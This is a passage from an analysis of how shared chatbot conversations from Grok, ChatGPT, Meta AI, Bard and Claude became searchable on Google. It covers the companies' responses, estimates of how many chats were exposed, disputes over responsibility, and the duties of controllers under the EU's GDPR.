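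xAI does not appear to have made any public statement about the August exposure. According to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, xAI deleted the sharing feature. This is probably wrong, because Yan and colleagues collected shared Grok chats dated as late as October 2025, and the Madrid team could still open shared chats in 2026. xAI may still have made an unannounced change, such as keeping the share button but adding noindex to the shared pages.

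xAI (2025) came closest to an explanation in its consumer FAQ, where it tells users that a link they post publicly, for example on social media, "may be subject to indexing by a search engine". The share button carried no such warning. The FAQ is dated 12 May 2025, three months before the Forbes report, but xAI may have added the note later, by June 2026 at the latest.

xAI has responded faster to other problems. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading much more of customers' code than it needed. The uploads appeared to stop soon afterwards, and within days the company promised to delete everything it had received, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Customers had not asked for those uploads, whereas xAI could argue that users had asked for the share links.

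### Four other companies

Shared chats from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also turned up in search results between 2023 and 2026.

| Chatbot and date | What users read when sharing | Separate choice about search engines | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, September 2023 | "Anyone with the link" could see the chat | No | Google fixed the fault, apparently within about a day |
| ChatGPT, July–August 2025 | A label next to a checkbox mentioned search engines | Yes, off by default | OpenAI removed the option within days |
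| Meta AI, June–August 2025 | A disclaimer about a public feed | None reported | Meta still allowed indexing in August |
| Claude, September 2025 | No warning about search engines | No | Results left Google on the day Forbes published |
| Claude, July 2026 | "Anyone with a link" could see the chat | No | Chats left Google within about two days |
| Grok, August 2025 | Only that Grok had copied the link | No | xAI made no known statement |

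The closest precedent for the exposure of Grok conversations is Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. Bard's share pages lacked a noindex instruction, so Google's crawler collected them. Willison (2023), in *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results*, described this as a mistake. Grok launched two months later, so the problem was already public when xAI built its share button.

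#### ChatGPT

OpenAI gave its users much more notice than xAI did. Fast Company, which broke the ChatGPT story, noted that shared chats stayed out of search unless users made them discoverable. Users did that by creating a link and then ticking a box, which appears unticked in a screenshot Willison published.

OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear", according to *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025), but then changed its mind. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, said the option to make chats discoverable created "too many opportunities" for people to share things by accident. In the statement, which Search Engine Land reproduces, he promised that the change would reach all users by the next morning and said OpenAI was working to remove the chats from search engines. Stuckey announced only the end of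 this option, although some reports say that OpenAI scrapped sharing altogether.

Published counts of the exposed ChatGPT conversations run from about 4,500 to nearly 100,000 because people counted different things:

- Nearly 4,500 came up in Fast Company's Google search. Shopifreaks' *Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations* (2025) notes that this was probably a fraction of the exposed chats.
- Nearly 50,000 is the number that OpenAI had removed from Google's index, by the count in Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025).
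- Nearly 100,000 is the size of a collection that a researcher scraped, or copied automatically, from chats that Google had indexed. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes it.

One search shows only some of the matching pages, while a scraper can gather results from many searches, so the largest figure is the best minimum estimate of how many ChatGPT conversations were searchable. Forbes's count of 370,000 Grok conversations is about eighty times the first ChatGPT count but less than four times the size of the scraped collection.

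OpenAI's clean-up did not cover web archives. Digital Digging found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports on a larger set in the same archive that includes Grok conversations.

#### Meta AI

In Meta's app, sharing a conversation could post it to a public feed called Discover, and Google indexed some of the posts. Horne (2026) points out in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* that the users involved had ignored or misunderstood a disclaimer. Martin and Nolan cite Business Insider's finding that Meta still let search engines list shared chats in August 2025.

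#### Claude

Some shared Claude chats appeared in Google even though Anthropic had tried to keep them out by blocking crawlers through robots.txt, which OpenAI and xAI had not done. Martin (2025) reported in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* on 8 September that Google estimated it had indexed just under 600 of them. Unlike Grok's share pages, Anthropic's did not expose files that users had uploaded, although Claude's replies sometimes quoted from them.

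Google's estimates of 370,000 Grok chats and 600 Claude chats differ by a factor of about 600, which is hard to explain by popularity alone. Yan and colleagues' collection, which draws on web archives rather than Google, has only about 15 times as many Grok conversations as Claude conversations. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic's crawler block kept many chats out of Google.

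In July 2026 Reddit users found Claude chats in Google again. *Think before you link* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, puts the reported number at more than 200. On 27 July Search Engine Journal found that the share pages had both a robots.txt block and a noindex header, which conflict. The header may have been new, since many outlets had reported that the pages lacked one, but WIRED traced the block back to at least September 2025. WIRED also found that Bing still listed about 612 results after the chats had disappeared from Google.

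The fix was also incomplete. Artifacts, which are documents and small apps that people make with Claude, have their own web addresses outside the blocked section. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reports that they were still in Google's search results that Monday afternoon, and Mishcon de Reya could still bring up a list of them in August. Nolan's (2026) *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* reports that many of the shared chats also remained open to anyone with the link.

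Anthropic now tells users on its help page *Public links for shared chats* that every shared chat carries noindex, and advises them to "treat a public link as public". Noindex will work in Google only if Anthropic has lifted the robots.txt block, which it doesn't mention there.

### Who was responsible

Google blames the websites. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance told Martin that publishers have "full control over whether they are indexed", and the company repeated the point in 2026. Aaj News' *Hundreds of Anthropic Claude chats exposed in search engine results* quotes a spokesperson as saying of site owners' instructions, "We always respect those directives".

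For Grok this is largely right, since there is no sign that Google ignored an instruction. But xAI had that control, and the people whose names and illnesses were in the chats had no say in how the site treated crawlers. "Full control" is also less simple than it sounds, because Google listed some Claude share pages even though Anthropic had blocked Google's crawler. According to MediaPost, Google removes search results only in limited circumstances, guided mostly by local law.

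Anthropic puts more of the responsibility on users. Its spokesperson Gabby Curtis said in 2025 that the Claude chats were visible only because users had posted the links online. One user whose chat was visible told Martin that they had not posted the link. Anthropic could still be right if a recipient posted it, but the user would have had no control over that.

xAI makes nearly the same argument in its FAQ, with less to support it. Anthropic says that it gives search engines no directory or sitemap (a site's own list of its pages) for shared chats. xAI has published no such assurance about Grok. Martin writes that Grok's links were "made available to search engines", and Nolan that they were published automatically on Grok's website. If xAI did supply a list, it wouldn't matter where users posted their links. Neither reporter explains how the addresses reached Google, so their wording can't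 settle the question.

Even if users had posted all 370,000 links themselves, they may not have wanted the chats to appear in Google search results. Someone who posts a link on a small forum accepts that its members may read the conversation, but has not obviously agreed to let an employer find it by searching for the poster's name.

Critics object to the wording of the share buttons. Mishcon de Reya argues that users may reasonably take "Anyone with a link" to mean only the people who receive the link. Grok's users had even less information. Lambert and Clifford, the two users Forbes interviewed, both misunderstood what sharing would do. The criticism doesn't apply to everyone who pressed the button, because some were marketers who deliberately used it to get chats into Google's results.

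A clearer warning might not have been enough. ChatGPT users had to tick a box to let a shared chat appear in search engines, and OpenAI still concluded that too many people could share things by accident. Keeping shared pages out of search by default also protects people who don't read the warning.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In its privacy addendum for Europe, xAI (2025) names X.AI LLC as the controller for Grok.

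Article 25 requires controllers to protect data by default, which includes ensuring that personal data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Digital Journal argues that Grok's crawlable share pages conflict with this rule. xAI could reply that the user intervened by pressing "share". That reply is weak if the user thought the button only made a link for a colleague. It is weaker still for a patient or an ex-partner whose name the user typed in, because that person did not intervene at all.

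xAI also needs a legal basis for handling the data. To provide Grok it relies on its contract with the user or, failing that, on "legitimate interests". Someone who appears in another person's chat has no contract with xAI. The company would therefore probably have to argue that its interest in hosting the page was not outweighed by that person's privacy.

The rules on data breaches are harder to apply. According to Digital Journal, searchable share pages fit the GDPR's definition of a breach even though nobody hacked anything. If so, xAI would have had to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. However, the definition requires a breach of security, and xAI could argue that the pages worked as intended.

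Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who hold links or copies of an erasure request. Those controllers could include search engines and archives. xAI accepts deletion requests from people who don't use Grok, so someone named in another user's chat can ask the company directly.

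SpaceXSI's current terms of service make users responsible for what they enter, reserve the company's right to publish it and, where the law allows, require users to give up class actions. These terms date from October 2026, so they can't establish what users had agreed to in August 2025. A contract with one user also can't waive someone else's data protection rights.

Press coverage of the exposure mentions no regulatory action or lawsuit over Grok's share links, though there may have been complaints, since data protection authorities don't announce every one they receive. Cases about images that people made with Grok concern a different feature. The Madrid researchers sent their 2026 findings to data protection authorities, but their study was about trackers rather than search results. LeakyLM also mentions an American class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google, filed on 31 March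 2026, over Perplexity's use of trackers.
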